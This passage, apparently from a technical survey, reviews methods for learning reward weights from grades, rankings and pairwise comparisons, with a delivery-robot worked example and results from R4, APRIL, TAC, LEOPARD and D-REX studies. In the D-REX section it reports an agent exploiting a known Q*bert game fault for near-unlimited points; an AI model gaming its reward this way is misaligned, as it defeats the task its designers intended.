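Kharyal and colleagues prove that the rewards which minimise this loss are exactly those that correctly order every pair of runs from different grades. They call this set complete because it includes every such reward, and minimal because it includes no others. For the robot, the set contains every reward with a positive parcel weight and a penalty between 2/3 and 2 times that weight. The proof assumes that the grades contain no errors, that the reward model can represent the person's true reward, and that the soft ranks equal the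 exact ones. A further theorem relaxes the last assumption, allowing each soft rank to be wrong by up to about 0.45 when there are three grades.

Kharyal and colleagues describe R4 as the first rating-based method with this guarantee. A max-margin fit without slack also stays inside the same set, because the constraints w·d > 0 define it directly. The max-margin rule then selects one member of the set, whereas R4's guarantee does not determine which member training will find. Penalties of 0.7 and 1.9 parcels both satisfy the guarantee, but they would make the robot behave very differently.

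An analysis of R4 for grades with errors shows that the loss for a run is smallest when its rank equals the average grade people would give it. The runs are then ordered correctly as long as better runs get higher grades on average, even if individual grades are often wrong. A person who consistently prefers reckless runs would still reverse the order. The analysis leaves out the randomness in how R4 picks runs by their recorded grade, so it supports the claim that the method tolerates errors but doesn't prove it for the full procedure.

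### How R4 performed

Kharyal and colleagues first used grades that a program computed from the true reward. On three simulated tasks with a fixed set of runs, agents trained on R4's reward learned significantly faster or reached higher returns than agents trained with White and colleagues' loss. The training was otherwise identical, so the loss accounts for the difference.

They then let the agent collect new runs and receive grades as it learned, on six tasks that included walking and running. They also compared R4 with three methods that learn from pairwise comparisons. R4 learned significantly faster than all three on three tasks and reached higher final returns on four. One grade and one comparison each counted as one unit of feedback, although a comparison requires a person to watch two clips. Counting clips instead would fairly reflect the person's time. R4 also had its own schedule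 for requesting feedback and its own way of choosing clips. It did about as well without these additions on two of the three tasks where they checked.

Eight people graded clips of behaviour in a study. Seven graded Reacher, a two-jointed arm that has to move its tip to a target, and six graded Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling. They could choose how many grades to use and could add a lower one if a clip was worse than any they had seen. They used between 4 and 12 grades, some of which contained a single clip. Kharyal and colleagues used 100 assigned grades per person and task and trained five reward models for each person.

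| Task | Final return with R4 | Final return with White and colleagues' loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −27.7 | −44.6 |
| Hopper | 1,410 | 724 |

Both differences are statistically significant. People often gave different grades to clips with similar true returns, but the agents learned almost as well from these grades as from the computed ones. In a survey, participants rated the overall workload at about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7.

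The study's instructions described good and bad behaviour for each task in detail, including that several hops in a row are better than one. Most participants also worked in computing, three of them in reinforcement learning. A robot's owner might not have this help, and the participants' grades are likely to follow the true reward more closely than those of someone with only a vague idea of what they want.

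Kharyal and colleagues recommend grades partly because they can express absolute quality. If both runs in a pair are terrible, a comparison only shows which is less terrible, but a rater can grade both "bad". R4 collects this information but does not use it, because its loss depends only on the order of the returns. The threshold method keeps it in the boundaries, which set the score a run needs to count as good.

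### Grading the comparison

*Beyond Binary Preferences*, published in March 2026, also uses ordinal regression, but the grades apply to comparisons between responses rather than to individual responses. A person sees two responses from a language model and says how much better one is, for example "slightly better" or "significantly better". Two terrible responses can therefore receive "significantly better" if one is much worse than the other.

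The boundaries therefore divide up the difference between two scores, where the threshold method of Shashua and Levin divides up the scores themselves. With reward weights, this difference is w·d. Suppose the robot's owner says that A is slightly better than B and that B is much better than C. With a parcel weight of 1, A leads B by p − 1 and B leads C by 2 − p. If a "much better" lead must exceed a "slightly better" one, then

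p − 1 < 2 − p

p < 1.5

The complete ranking allowed any penalty from 1 to 2 parcels, so the owner's two words halved the range. Grading the four runs separately would not have done this, because A and B are both good.

Developers of language models had already been using such answers, with numbers chosen by hand. One common method requires a lead of 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". *Beyond Binary Preferences* learns the boundaries from the data instead. In the version that worked best, the probability of each answer follows from the score difference through a logistic curve:

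P(answer) = σ(upper boundary − w·d) − σ(lower boundary − w·d)

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), and the boundaries are those on either side of the answer's interval. The paper uses the difference between a neural network's outputs in place of w·d. Training fits the scores and boundaries to maximize the probability of the recorded answers.

If every answer falls in the right interval, multiplying all the scores and boundaries by the same number above 1 makes the answers even more probable, so no finite values fit best. A penalty on the squared boundaries prevents this, much as the term ½‖w‖² keeps the weights small in the max-margin problem.

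The experiments covered three language models, two benchmarks and two data sets with seven possible answers, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". The logistic version with boundaries symmetric around zero had the highest overall score in 7 of the 12 combinations. A margin-based version, which adds a penalty for every boundary the difference is on the wrong side of, scored highest in one. Methods with hand-chosen numbers scored highest in the other four, so learning the boundaries gave better results more often than not, but not reliably.

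The paper also compares the symmetric version with a model trained only on which response was preferred. The symmetric version made 282 errors, and the other model made 433. When the symmetric version scored the wrong response higher, the average difference was 0.5, compared with 3.8 for the other model, a reduction of 87 per cent. The error counts are a fair comparison, but the 87 per cent may exaggerate the improvement, because the scale of the scores is arbitrary and the penalty on the boundaries tends to keep the symmetric version's scores small. Dividing each of these differences by the typical difference between that model's scores would show how much of the reduction remains.

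The symmetric version predicted the exact level for 30 per cent of the answers left out of training and came within one level for 73 per cent. Models trained with hand-chosen numbers, with boundaries fitted afterwards, did much worse, predicting at most 16 per cent exactly. The method also worked well when the researchers shifted every answer by one level, because the learned boundaries can adjust for a consistent tendency to exaggerate or understate.

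### When the grades are numbers

Scores on a numerical scale go further and state the size of every gap. Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr (2016), in *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories*, have an expert give each trajectory a number and find the weights by linear regression:

minimise Σ (w·μᵢ − vᵢ)²

where vᵢ is the score of trajectory i. If the numbers are accurate, very few are needed. Suppose the robot's owner values a parcel at 2 and a near-collision at −3, and scores A at 4 and B at 3. From A we get 2w₁ = 4, and from B we get 3w₁ + w₂ = 3, so the weights are (2, −3). Two scores have determined what the grades of all four runs left open. In general, regression needs as many linearly independent trajectories as there are features.

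Grades give only an order, even when they are written as numbers. Least squares ranked B above A in the example at the start because it treated them as ordinary numbers. Chu and Keerthi tested a regression that does the same on their eight data sets, each divided into ten grades. On every data set, it chose the wrong grade significantly more often than the best ordinal method, by about 3 to 6 percentage points. They had put the same number of examples in each grade, which makes the true gaps between grades uneven. The gaps between grades that people assign may well be uneven too.

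Rounding alone does less harm. Burchfiel and colleagues tested this on a satellite image divided into 1,350 squares, where roads had a high reward and trees a low one. A program acted as the expert and rounded each trajectory's score to one of a fixed number of evenly spaced values. With 30 random trajectories and only five possible values, the learned reward led to a policy worth over 80 per cent of the best one. In another test, they changed each score at random by up to 100 per cent of its size, and nine trajectories were enough for a policy worth almost 80 per cent of the best. Both percentages count the lowest reward on the map as zero, which brings any policy's result closer to 100. The program also computed every score from a true linear reward, whereas a person who gives a trajectory four stars may have no such reward in mind.

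They also prove a bound on how much a policy can lose through errors in the scores:

loss ≤ 2(δ + ε)

Here δ is the largest error in the expert's scores and ε is the largest gap between a recorded score and the fitted one. The bound holds when the feature totals of both the truly best policy and the learned policy are weighted averages of the scored trajectories' feature totals. This condition is demanding because a weighted average can't score higher than the best trajectory in it, so at least one scored trajectory must already be as good as the best policy.

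A more general version of the result covers policies that go beyond the examples, but it allows larger errors. If the robot learned to deliver four parcels without a near-collision, its feature totals would be twice those of run A, and the error in its predicted score could be as large as 2(δ + ε), compared with δ + ε for run A.

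## How well have rankings produced usable reward weights?

The weights that Castro and colleagues fitted to ranked taxi drivers looked plausible, but no driver followed them. Three other studies offer firmer tests. In the first, an agent learned good behaviour from about 15 comparisons. In the second, adding a ranking made no visible difference. The third study's weights mostly agreed well with a known reward, but no agent was trained on them.

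### Learning from about 15 comparisons

Akrour and colleagues developed APRIL with robot swarms in mind. Someone observing a swarm may be able to say which of two behaviours is better but cannot demonstrate the task or write a reward for it. In APRIL, the agent performs a new behaviour and an expert compares it with the best one so far. The agent then refits its weights by solving the soft-margin problem and chooses what to perform next.

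Nobody has to design the features, because the agent groups its own sensor and motor readings into clusters of similar situations and uses the share of time it spends in each cluster as a feature. But a situation that no earlier trajectory reached has a weight of zero, so an agent that only maximised its current score would have no reason to explore it.

APRIL gets round this by considering both answers the expert might give. For a candidate x and the best behaviour so far, b, it solves the soft-margin problem twice. Adding x ≻ b to the earlier comparisons gives weights w⁺, and adding b ≻ x gives w⁻. The candidate's value is then

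value(x) = w⁺·μₓ / F(w⁺) + w⁻·μ_b / F(w⁻)

where F is the minimised objective, ½‖w‖² plus the penalty for slack. A high F means that an answer is hard to reconcile with the earlier ones, so that answer counts for less. The agent performs the candidate with the highest value, averaged over several simulated runs if the outcome is random.

Suppose the delivery robot's owner has said that A ≻ B and B ≻ C, and K is 100. One candidate run has six parcels and three near-collisions. If the owner preferred it to A, the weights would be (4, −5), with F = 20.5 and a score of 9 for the new run. If the owner preferred A, the weights would stay at (2, −3), with F = 6.5 and a score of 4 for A. The candidate's value is therefore 9/20.5 + 4/6.5, or about 1.05. Run E, with four parcels and two near-collisions, has a value of 0.63, because the owner's first answer already implies that A ranks above it. The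 robot would therefore perform the six-parcel run.

Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL on two simulated problems. In the mountain-car problem, a car has to reach the top of a hill. In the other, the agent chooses the dose of a cancer drug over 12 months, trading tumour size against the drug's toxicity. A program supplied the preferences in both. For the car, it preferred the run that reached the top soonest or, if none did, came closest. For the drug, it preferred the treatment that ended with the lowest sum of tumour size and toxicity.

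Akrour and colleagues mainly tested APRIL against Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which received a complete expert trajectory at the start. That algorithm found the best policy in its second round on the cancer problem and after seven rounds, on average, on the mountain car. APRIL caught up after 15 comparisons on both problems, averaged over 101 runs. A general-purpose optimiser did not catch up in the time allowed. Akrour and colleagues conclude that a couple of dozen comparisons can be enough.

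That number is probably optimistic for a human judge. The program applied the same exact rule every time and could tell apart trajectories that would look identical to a person. Both problems are also small, with two observed measurements and one action at each step.

### A ranking that made no difference

Van der Wijden (2016), in *Preference-driven demonstration ranking for inverse reinforcement learning*, used a real industrial robot arm that had to pull a moulded part through a tool that snaps off three small discs. She recorded 14 demonstrations by guiding the arm by hand, then replayed and filmed them. In an online survey, 78 people each compared seven pairs of films, which gave 546 answers. Only 65 per cent of the answers named a winner, and the rest were ties or "I don't know".

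She used the answers to score each demonstration, then turned the scores into importance weights, which determine how strongly the learner should imitate each one. One version made these weights proportional to the scores, while the other used only the order of the scores, giving three demonstrations weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. An inverse reinforcement-learning algorithm then fitted weights for 26 features, and a second algorithm used those feature weights to train the arm's motion in simulation.

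She tested this on four sets of three demonstrations, ranging from all poor to all good, and produced nine motions with each weighting method for each set. Neither version was clearly better than weighting the three demonstrations equally.

Van der Wijden offers two explanations. The demonstrations may have been too alike, since they differed mainly in when the arm began to move towards the tool, or the features may have been too coarse to give them different rewards. The fitted feature weights were similar with and without the ranking, and the training algorithm seemed to work as intended, so the problem probably arose before training.

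Either problem would also weaken a max-margin fit. Similar behaviours have short difference vectors, which have little effect on the weights unless K is large. If the behaviours differ in only one respect, all the difference vectors lie along nearly the same line and provide little information about the other weights.

With coarse features, two motions can look different to a person but have the same feature totals, which makes their difference vector zero. The comparison then has a slack of exactly 1 whatever the weights are, so it has no effect on the fit.

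The experiment is still only indirect evidence about max-margin fitting, because it used the ranking to set importance weights rather than constraints. Importance weights make the learner imitate a poor demonstration less strongly, whereas a constraint w·d ≥ 1 pushes the reward weights away from whatever distinguishes the poor demonstration from the better one.

The ranking given to the learner also differed from people's judgements. When people picked a winner between two demonstrations that broke off different numbers of discs, they chose the one that broke off more 81 per cent of the time. But a simulation could not predict whether a disc would break, so van der Wijden ranked the demonstrations for the learner, and judged the results, using a score that left out the number of discs. This score put the only demonstration that broke off all three discs in fifth place. One of the three "good"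 demonstrations broke off a single disc and ranked 12th of 14 when discs counted.

She cautions that nine motions per case are too few to rule out a benefit. She recommends recording more varied demonstrations and improving the features.

### Measuring agreement with a ranking

The third study measures how well the weights reproduce a ranking, using the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*. This is the score from −1 to 1 that helped practitioners tune the Lunar Lander weights by hand. It is defined as

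TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the reward puts in the same order as the person, and Q the number it reverses. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y the number tied only in the person's ranking. The formula is Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of agreement between rankings. It uses only the pairs that the person compared, so it works for a partial ranking. Multiplying all the weights by a positive number doesn't change its value.

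The delivery robot's least-squares weights reverse one of the owner's six pairs, so their TAC is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Weights of (1, −1) get five pairs right and tie A with B, so their TAC is 5/√(6 × 5), or 0.91. If we count only the three comparisons between neighbours, the TAC of the least-squares weights drops to 0.33, even with the same weights and ranking. TAC values are therefore comparable only if they come from similar sets of pairs. When there are no ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + TAC)/2, so a TAC of 0.9 means that 95 per cent are in the right order.

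### Comparing imagined behaviours

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues want to fit reward weights without trial runs in the environment. This would help where such runs are slow or dangerous, as in medicine.

Their method first needs features. A language model plays a person with a stake in the task, and another copy of the same model interviews it about what matters. The researchers drop any objective that the available observations can't measure and write each remaining one as a short program. The language model also estimates the lowest and highest value of each feature at one time step. Multiplying these values by the number of steps usually gives the range of the feature's total. The traffic task, for example, has 300 steps, so a feature between 0 and 1 at each step has a total between 0 and 300.

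The method then draws totals at random from these ranges. An imagined trajectory is a list of feature totals, such as "five parcels and two near-collisions", with no recording of the behaviour. The two trajectories in a pair differ in at most two features, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect a judge to answer more reliably with only one trade-off to consider. The totals can differ by as much as the ranges allow, which avoids the short difference vectors that may have caused problems in the Delft experiment. But some of the imagined trajectories may be physically impossible, and nobody has yet tested whether people can judge them sensibly.

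If the answers contain no errors, the linear program finds the weights. Otherwise the method uses a logistic fit. It assumes that the probability of preferring one trajectory to another is 1/(1 + e^(−w·d)) and picks the weights w that make the recorded answers most probable.

They tested the method on setting lockdown rules in a pandemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and controlling automated vehicles on a highway. Each task had two versions of the true reward. A program answered the comparisons using the true reward, either 1,000 times without errors or 2,000 times with some. The alternative was to have a language model write the reward from a detailed description. The TACs with the true reward were:

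| Task | 2,000 comparisons with errors | Reward written from a detailed description |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, first objective | 0.73 | No higher than 0.14 |
| Pandemic, second objective | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| Diabetes, first objective | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| Diabetes, second objective | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Traffic, second objective | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The comparisons also did much better on the first traffic objective, but worse on the second diabetes and second traffic objectives. The second traffic objective is the average speed of all the vehicles, which is easy to put into words.

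In another test, a language model answered the comparisons after reading a description like one a careful person might write. On the first diabetes objective, the resulting weights had a TAC of 0.85, against 0.27 for a reward written directly from the same description. On the first traffic objective, the weights from comparisons did worse than the directly written reward, with a TAC close to zero against 0.27.

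Success depends largely on the features. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues replaced the designed features with raw observations, the TAC fell from 0.74 to 0.44 on the first diabetes objective, from 0.71 to 0.07 on the second, and from 0.94 to about zero on the second pandemic objective. Raw observations include many variables irrelevant to the objective, and the rule for choosing questions tends to select pairs that differ in these variables because their weights are highly uncertain.

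In all of these tests, a program judged the trajectories in place of a person. The true reward can only score real trajectories, so the researchers built a substitute that could score imagined ones, and they fitted it to the true reward's ranking of the evaluation trajectories. The program's answers therefore contained information about the test, an advantage the written rewards did not have.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also report that their method, which learns from imagined trajectories, needed no more comparisons than two methods that learn from real ones. But their method fitted a few weights and selected which pairs to compare, while the other two fitted neural networks and compared random pairs, so the result doesn't show that imagined trajectories are as informative as real ones.

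### From agreement to behaviour

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not train a policy on the learned rewards, because training in these environments takes a lot of compute. They argue that TAC is still a strong measure because it covers how a reward ranks all kinds of trajectories, while a trained policy shows only what the reward ranks highest. But an agent searches for the highest-ranked trajectories, and TAC gives a ranking mistake among them no more weight than one between two mediocre trajectories.

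An example from Muslimani and colleagues shows how much one misordered pair can matter. A reward gives 10 points for driving safely, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A policy that drives safely 90 per cent of the time and crashes the other 10 per cent has an expected return of 4, so it outranks staying parked. Most people would rank staying parked higher. The reward orders the other five pairs correctly, which gives a TAC of 0.67. The mistake is harmless if the agent can learn to drive safely every time. If a 10 per cent risk of crashing is the best it can do, it will drive when it should stay parked.

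There is some evidence that a higher TAC leads to better training. In the same paper, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of rewards for an agent on a small grid. The agent has to keep itself fed and can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The practitioners picked the reward that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time without the TAC and 93 per cent of the time with it. This was a favourable case, because the number of steps without hunger was used both to produce the "expert" ranking behind the TAC and to judge the trained agents.

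The later Lunar Lander study by Muslimani and colleagues also trained agents on weights learned from a person's comparisons. One of the researchers judged 148 pairs of clips, and the team fitted the task's eight weights to those judgements, once with a logistic loss and once with a smooth version of TAC. They repeated each fit ten times with different random seeds and trained new agents on each resulting set of weights. The agents landed on the pad in 50 per cent of attempts with the logistic loss and 70 per cent with the smooth TAC, but the difference was not statistically significant. Weights fitted with the smooth TAC did about as well as those practitioners had tuned by hand using the TAC, and significantly better than weights tuned by hand without it.

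The task's standard reward uses the same features and led to a landing on the pad every time, so good weights exist, but the fits often missed them. Across the ten fits with the logistic loss, the average landing rate was 50 per cent, with a standard error of 17 percentage points. An error that large is possible only if about half of the fits produced agents that nearly always landed on the pad and the other half produced agents that almost never did. The same comparisons could therefore lead to success or failure depending on the random seed.

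Muslimani and colleagues then tried to encourage fast driving in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing game. They fitted a single weight, on progress along the track, to 1,429 comparisons that a program had labelled by lap time. New agents trained with the smooth TAC's weight averaged 270.7 seconds a lap, against 276.0 with the standard reward, whose weights experts had set.

The result for aggressive driving was mixed. The researchers fitted the overtaking and collision weights to 118 comparisons that favoured trajectories with more collisions, off-track driving and overtaking attempts. The smooth TAC raised the overtaking weight from 0.5 to 2.7 and cut the collision penalty to nearly zero. Agents trained with these weights collided and left the track significantly more often than agents trained on the standard reward, but they did not try to overtake significantly more often or finish in better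 positions. Contact could send a car into a spin, and leaving the track slowed it down.

An agent can also behave well when the learned reward is poor. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) warns that a new agent can fail to learn the task from a reward even when the agent that produced the training data behaves correctly. The APRIL experiments do not rule this out, because they measured the best policy found during the search and did not train a new agent on the final weights. An owner who only needs one robot to work in one building could keep that policy and discard the weights, but to use the weights on another robot, they would first have to train a new agent on them and watch what it does.

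## How does this compare with other ways of learning from preferences?

A max-margin fit turns each comparison into a constraint, without modelling how likely the person was to give that answer. Most other methods model that probability. They differ mainly in what they fit, which can be a single weight vector, a distribution over weights, a neural network, or a policy with no separate reward.

### The Bradley–Terry model

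The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, converts the lead of one behaviour over another into a probability:

P(i preferred to j) = e^(w·μᵢ) / (e^(w·μᵢ) + e^(w·μⱼ)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·d))

Under the delivery robot's max-margin weights of (2, −3), run A leads run B by 1, so the owner should prefer A with probability 0.73. A leads D by 7, which gives 0.999. The logistic fit described earlier uses this model. It minimises the total logistic loss, shown here beside the hinge loss:

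logistic loss = log(1 + e^(−w·d))

hinge loss = max(0, 1 − w·d)

| Lead of the preferred run | Probability of the answer | Logistic loss | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 4 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 1 (A over B) | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 5 (C over D) | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0 |
| 7 (A over D) | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0 |

The hinge and logistic losses both rise almost linearly when the weights badly reverse an answer. The hinge loss stops at zero once the preferred behaviour's lead reaches 1, while the logistic loss keeps falling.

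The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people make random mistakes, mostly between behaviours with similar scores. At these weights the owner would choose B over A about 27 times in 100, but D over A only about once in 1,000. Error rates therefore show how far apart the scores are, which a plain ranking does not. If the owner judges the same pairs many times and picks A over B 73 per cent of the time and B over C 88 per cent of the time, A must lead B by 1 and B must lead C by 2. That gives weights of (3, −4) and a penalty of 1.33 parcels per near-collision, where the ranking alone allowed any penalty from 1 to 2.

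The hinge loss makes no use of these rates. Whether A wins 60 or 90 per cent of its comparisons with B, the lead that minimises the total slack for that pair is 1. But the extra information from a logistic fit is only as good as the assumption behind it. If the owner confuses A and B because the camera was badly placed, the fit will treat them as nearly equal in reward. (Some models tie the probability to regret, meaning how far each decision falls short of the best one available.)

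The two losses can also give different results when answers conflict. In the earlier cycle, where the owner's stray answer C ≻ A was added to the original three comparisons, the soft-margin weights penalised deliveries. A logistic fit to the same four answers gives about (0.49, −1.18), so deliveries earn reward and A comes first, although B still falls below C. The hinge loss pulls equally hard on every comparison that misses the margin, so the three comparisons in the cycle cancelled out. The logistic loss pulls harder on comparisons that fit badly, so some of the evidence from B ≻ C remains. One small example doesn't show that the logistic loss handles conflicts better in general.

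### What happens when every answer is consistent

As with graded comparisons, a logistic fit to consistent answers has no finite best weights. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, note the same problem for reward models in general.

The direction of the weights still settles down. Write w = cv, where v has length 1 and c is the length of w. For large c the total loss is approximately

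Σ e^(−c(v·d))

The comparison with the smallest lead dominates this sum, so the best direction is the one that makes the smallest lead as large as possible, which is the max-margin rule. For the robot's three neighbouring comparisons, the best near-collision penalty is 1.38 parcels if we hold the length of w at 3.6, the length of the max-margin weights. At ten times that length it is 1.49, and it approaches 1.5 as the length grows.

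Gradient descent on a logistic loss makes slow progress, because the loss flattens as the score gaps between ranked behaviours grow, and each step becomes shorter. Two people who fit the same ranking this way can therefore report different penalties because they stopped training at different times. Adding the term ½‖w‖² to the loss makes the solution unique, as it does in the max-margin problem.

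### Rankings of several behaviours

A person who puts four runs in order gives one answer, which a pairwise method splits into as many as six. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices instead. The owner picks the best of the four runs, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. With weights of (2, −3), the probability of the owner's ranking is

e⁴/(e⁴ + e³ + e² + e⁻³) × e³/(e³ + e² + e⁻³) × e²/(e² + e⁻³)

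= 0.66 × 0.73 × 0.99 = 0.48

For two runs, the Plackett–Luce model is the same as the Bradley–Terry model. For a top-k list, its likelihood uses only the first k factors. It doesn't require choosing how many implied pairs to include, a choice that affected the soft-margin weights.

Other partial orders are harder, because their probability is the sum over all the complete rankings that agree with them, and there can be an enormous number of those. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, avoid the sum with a method called LEOPARD. Each behaviour i contributes one factor, as if someone had chosen it from a group containing itself and everything ranked below it:

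e^(βR(i)) / (e^(βR(i)) + Σ e^(βR(k))), where the sum covers every k ranked below i

R is the score, and β measures how reliable that source of feedback is. A behaviour with nothing ranked below it contributes a factor of 1, and a pair that was not compared has no effect, as in the max-margin problem.

For the partial order A ≻ B, A ≻ C, C ≻ D, with β = 1 and the same weights, run A contributes 0.66 and C contributes 0.99, for a product of 0.66. This is exactly the total Plackett–Luce probability of the three complete rankings that agree with the order. But the two calculations don't always match. If two runs each rank above a third and all three have equal scores, LEOPARD's formula gives 1/4, while the Plackett–Luce probability that the third run comes last is 1/3.

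Brown, Ek and Mullins prove that if the total loss is below log 2, or about 0.69, the reward puts every compared pair in the right order. A single reversed pair would make one factor at most a half, so the loss would be at least log 2. The converse is false, since the weights (2, −3) reproduce the owner's complete ranking but have a loss of 0.73.

LEOPARD combines several kinds of feedback. Each pairwise comparison becomes a separate partial order, so contradictory answers cause no problem. Good demonstrations are ranked above everything the agent has done, and deliberately bad ones below it. If someone has also ranked the demonstrations, those rankings are added to the same order. A neural network then learns the reward, with a penalty on abrupt changes from one step to the next. The agent trains on this reward and produces new behaviour to compare, and the cycle repeats.

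Brown, Ek and Mullins tested LEOPARD against two rival methods on four simulated tasks, with half the feedback from comparisons and half from good demonstrations. The first rival learned a reward from the demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning, then adjusted it to fit the comparisons. The second, AILP, combined a preference loss with adversarial imitation, which trains the reward to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's. The table gives the average final return over 16 runs, with each rival at its best training setting.

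| Task | LEOPARD | Better of the two rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah (a running robot) | 5,650 | 1,540 |
| Cliff Walking (a grid with a dangerous edge) | 670 | 1 |
| Lunar Lander | −140 | −684 |
| Ant (a four-legged robot) | 2,630 | 150 |

These are large differences, but the tests favoured LEOPARD. A program generated the comparisons from the Bradley–Terry model that LEOPARD assumes. The researchers set the amount of feedback to what LEOPARD needed to do moderately well, and the other methods could not use the rankings of the demonstrations. With demonstrations alone, LEOPARD did better than inverse reinforcement learning on three tasks, but on Cliff Walking it averaged 580 against 849, even after the researchers removed three of LEOPARD's 16 runs as outliers and none of the other method's.

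More kinds of feedback did not always help. Replacing some of the good demonstrations with bad ones reduced the final return from 5,020 to 2,870 on Half Cheetah and from 3,000 to 754 on Ant. On Cliff Walking, it raised the return from 580 to 883. That was the highest return on the task, although according to the paper's text the full mixture of feedback did best.

LEOPARD's treatment of demonstrations also becomes wrong if the agent outperforms the demonstrator. If run A were a demonstration, LEOPARD would still rank it above a later run with four parcels and no near-collisions.

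*A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (Sikchi, Saran and colleagues, 2022) combines demonstrations and comparisons without the Bradley–Terry model. Its loss pulls the reward towards 0 on the worse behaviour in each pair and towards a fixed number k on the better one. This keeps the rewards on a known scale, which can make the agent's training easier. But it also spaces the ranks equally, as least squares does. If we give each of the robot's runs its own reward and apply the loss to all six pairs, A gets k, B gets 2k/3, C gets k/3 and D gets 0.

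### Keeping a distribution over the weights

A Bayesian method starts with a prior, which states how plausible each weight vector is before anyone answers a question. Every answer then multiplies the plausibility of each vector by the probability of that answer:

P(w given the answers) ∝ P(w) × Π 1/(1 + e^(−w·dₖ))

The result is a distribution over weights, which shows what is still uncertain given the data. If the owner's complete ranking is free of mistakes and all directions were equally plausible at the start, the penalty is between one and two parcels. The earlier run with six parcels and three near-collisions beats A if the penalty is below 4/3, which is true for 44 per cent of the remaining directions. The max-margin penalty of 1.5 ranks A higher, but this single value doesn't show that the decision is nearly even.

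An owner can also use the distribution to be cautious. The new run is worth 3 parcels at the lowest penalty and nothing at the highest, while A is always worth 2. An owner who wants to avoid the worst outcome should choose A, and one who can risk an experiment might try the new run.

The linear programs described earlier give a range of scores but not how probable each score is, and they may have no solution when answers conflict. A Bayesian fit still works in that case because it treats contradictory answers as improbable but possible.

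In Bıyık's experiments, the width of the distribution reflected how unusual participants' preferences were or how unsure they were of them. Among people judging a simulated car, the distribution over weights was wider for two with unusual preferences, one of whom preferred hitting another car to leaving the road. In a ball-throwing task, it was wider for people who were not sure how to compare throws that landed between the two baskets.

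The main drawback is the amount of computation required. The distribution usually has no simple formula, so the software samples from it by taking random steps through the possible weights, spending more time where they are more plausible. Bıyık writes that this is difficult in practice with many parameters, which limits the approach to simple rewards. For more complicated rewards, he uses Gaussian processes, which estimate a reward and its uncertainty without fixing a formula in advance. When several people have different aims, he fits a mixture of rewards.

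### Neural reward models

A neural reward model replaces w·φ(s) with a network that maps the state, or even a raw image, to a number. A trajectory's score is the sum of these numbers. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) established the standard method. People compare short clips of the agent's recent behaviour, the network learns to predict their choices through the Bradley–Terry model, and the agent trains on the network's reward. These steps repeat. Developers later used the same approach to train chatbots.

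T-REX, the earlier method of Brown, Goo and colleagues for learning from ranked demonstrations, removes the loop. Its successor D-REX, from Brown, Goo and Niekum, also removes the need for a person to rank them. D-REX trains a policy to copy unranked demonstrations, then deliberately makes the policy worse by replacing some of its actions with random ones. It ranks runs with less noise above runs with more, and doesn't compare runs with the same amount.

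For video games, Brown, Goo and Niekum used five noise levels with 20 runs each, which orders 4,000 of the 4,950 pairs of runs. They ranked the runs by assuming that more noise means worse play. When they checked this, average performance fell almost steadily as the noise increased.

The table compares D-REX with the best demonstration and with two standard imitation methods. One copies the demonstrator's actions directly, and the other, GAIL, uses adversarial imitation. The last seven tasks are Atari games.

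| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX | Better of the two imitation methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,168 | 2,072 | 2,700 |
| Half Cheetah | 188 | 973 | 85 |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 1,778 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 30 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 83 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | 8.6 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 1,014 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 554 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 427 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of the nine tasks. The figures for all the learning methods come from the best of three training runs, so a typical run would do worse. The Hopper result varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1,574. On Q*bert the agent exploited a known fault in the game that gives almost unlimited points, so its score is a poor measure of normal play.

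On Pong, D-REX did worse than a policy that copied the demonstrator, the same kind of policy it had used to generate its rankings. It also did worse than an agent that received a reward of one point for every time step, although it did better than that agent on the other six games. Without a person's rankings or the true score, a user would have had trouble discovering this failure before watching the agent play.

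Brown, Goo and Niekum also prove that an agent trained on a linear learned reward will beat the demonstrator if the demonstrator is far enough from optimal. The gap between the demonstrator's return and the best possible return must exceed the combined error from the reward and the agent's training. The bound multiplies the largest reward error at any state by 2/(1 − γ), so with a discount factor of 0.99, an error of 0.01 adds 2 to the required gap.

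The main advantage of a network is that nobody has to design the features. In the submarine game Seaquest, D-REX learned a large penalty for an imminent collision with an enemy, although no one had programmed a measure of that danger. A network might also help an owner whose features omit the flower bed, provided the flower bed appears in the network's input and in enough comparisons.

But with a network, the fitting problem is no longer convex, so different starting points can lead to different rewards. The owner can see from the max-margin weights that one near-collision cancels the reward for 1.5 parcels, and can add a comparison if they disagree. A network may have millions of parameters, and no single one is the penalty for a near-collision, so the owner has to infer the trade-off by testing many examples.

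### Learning a policy without a reward

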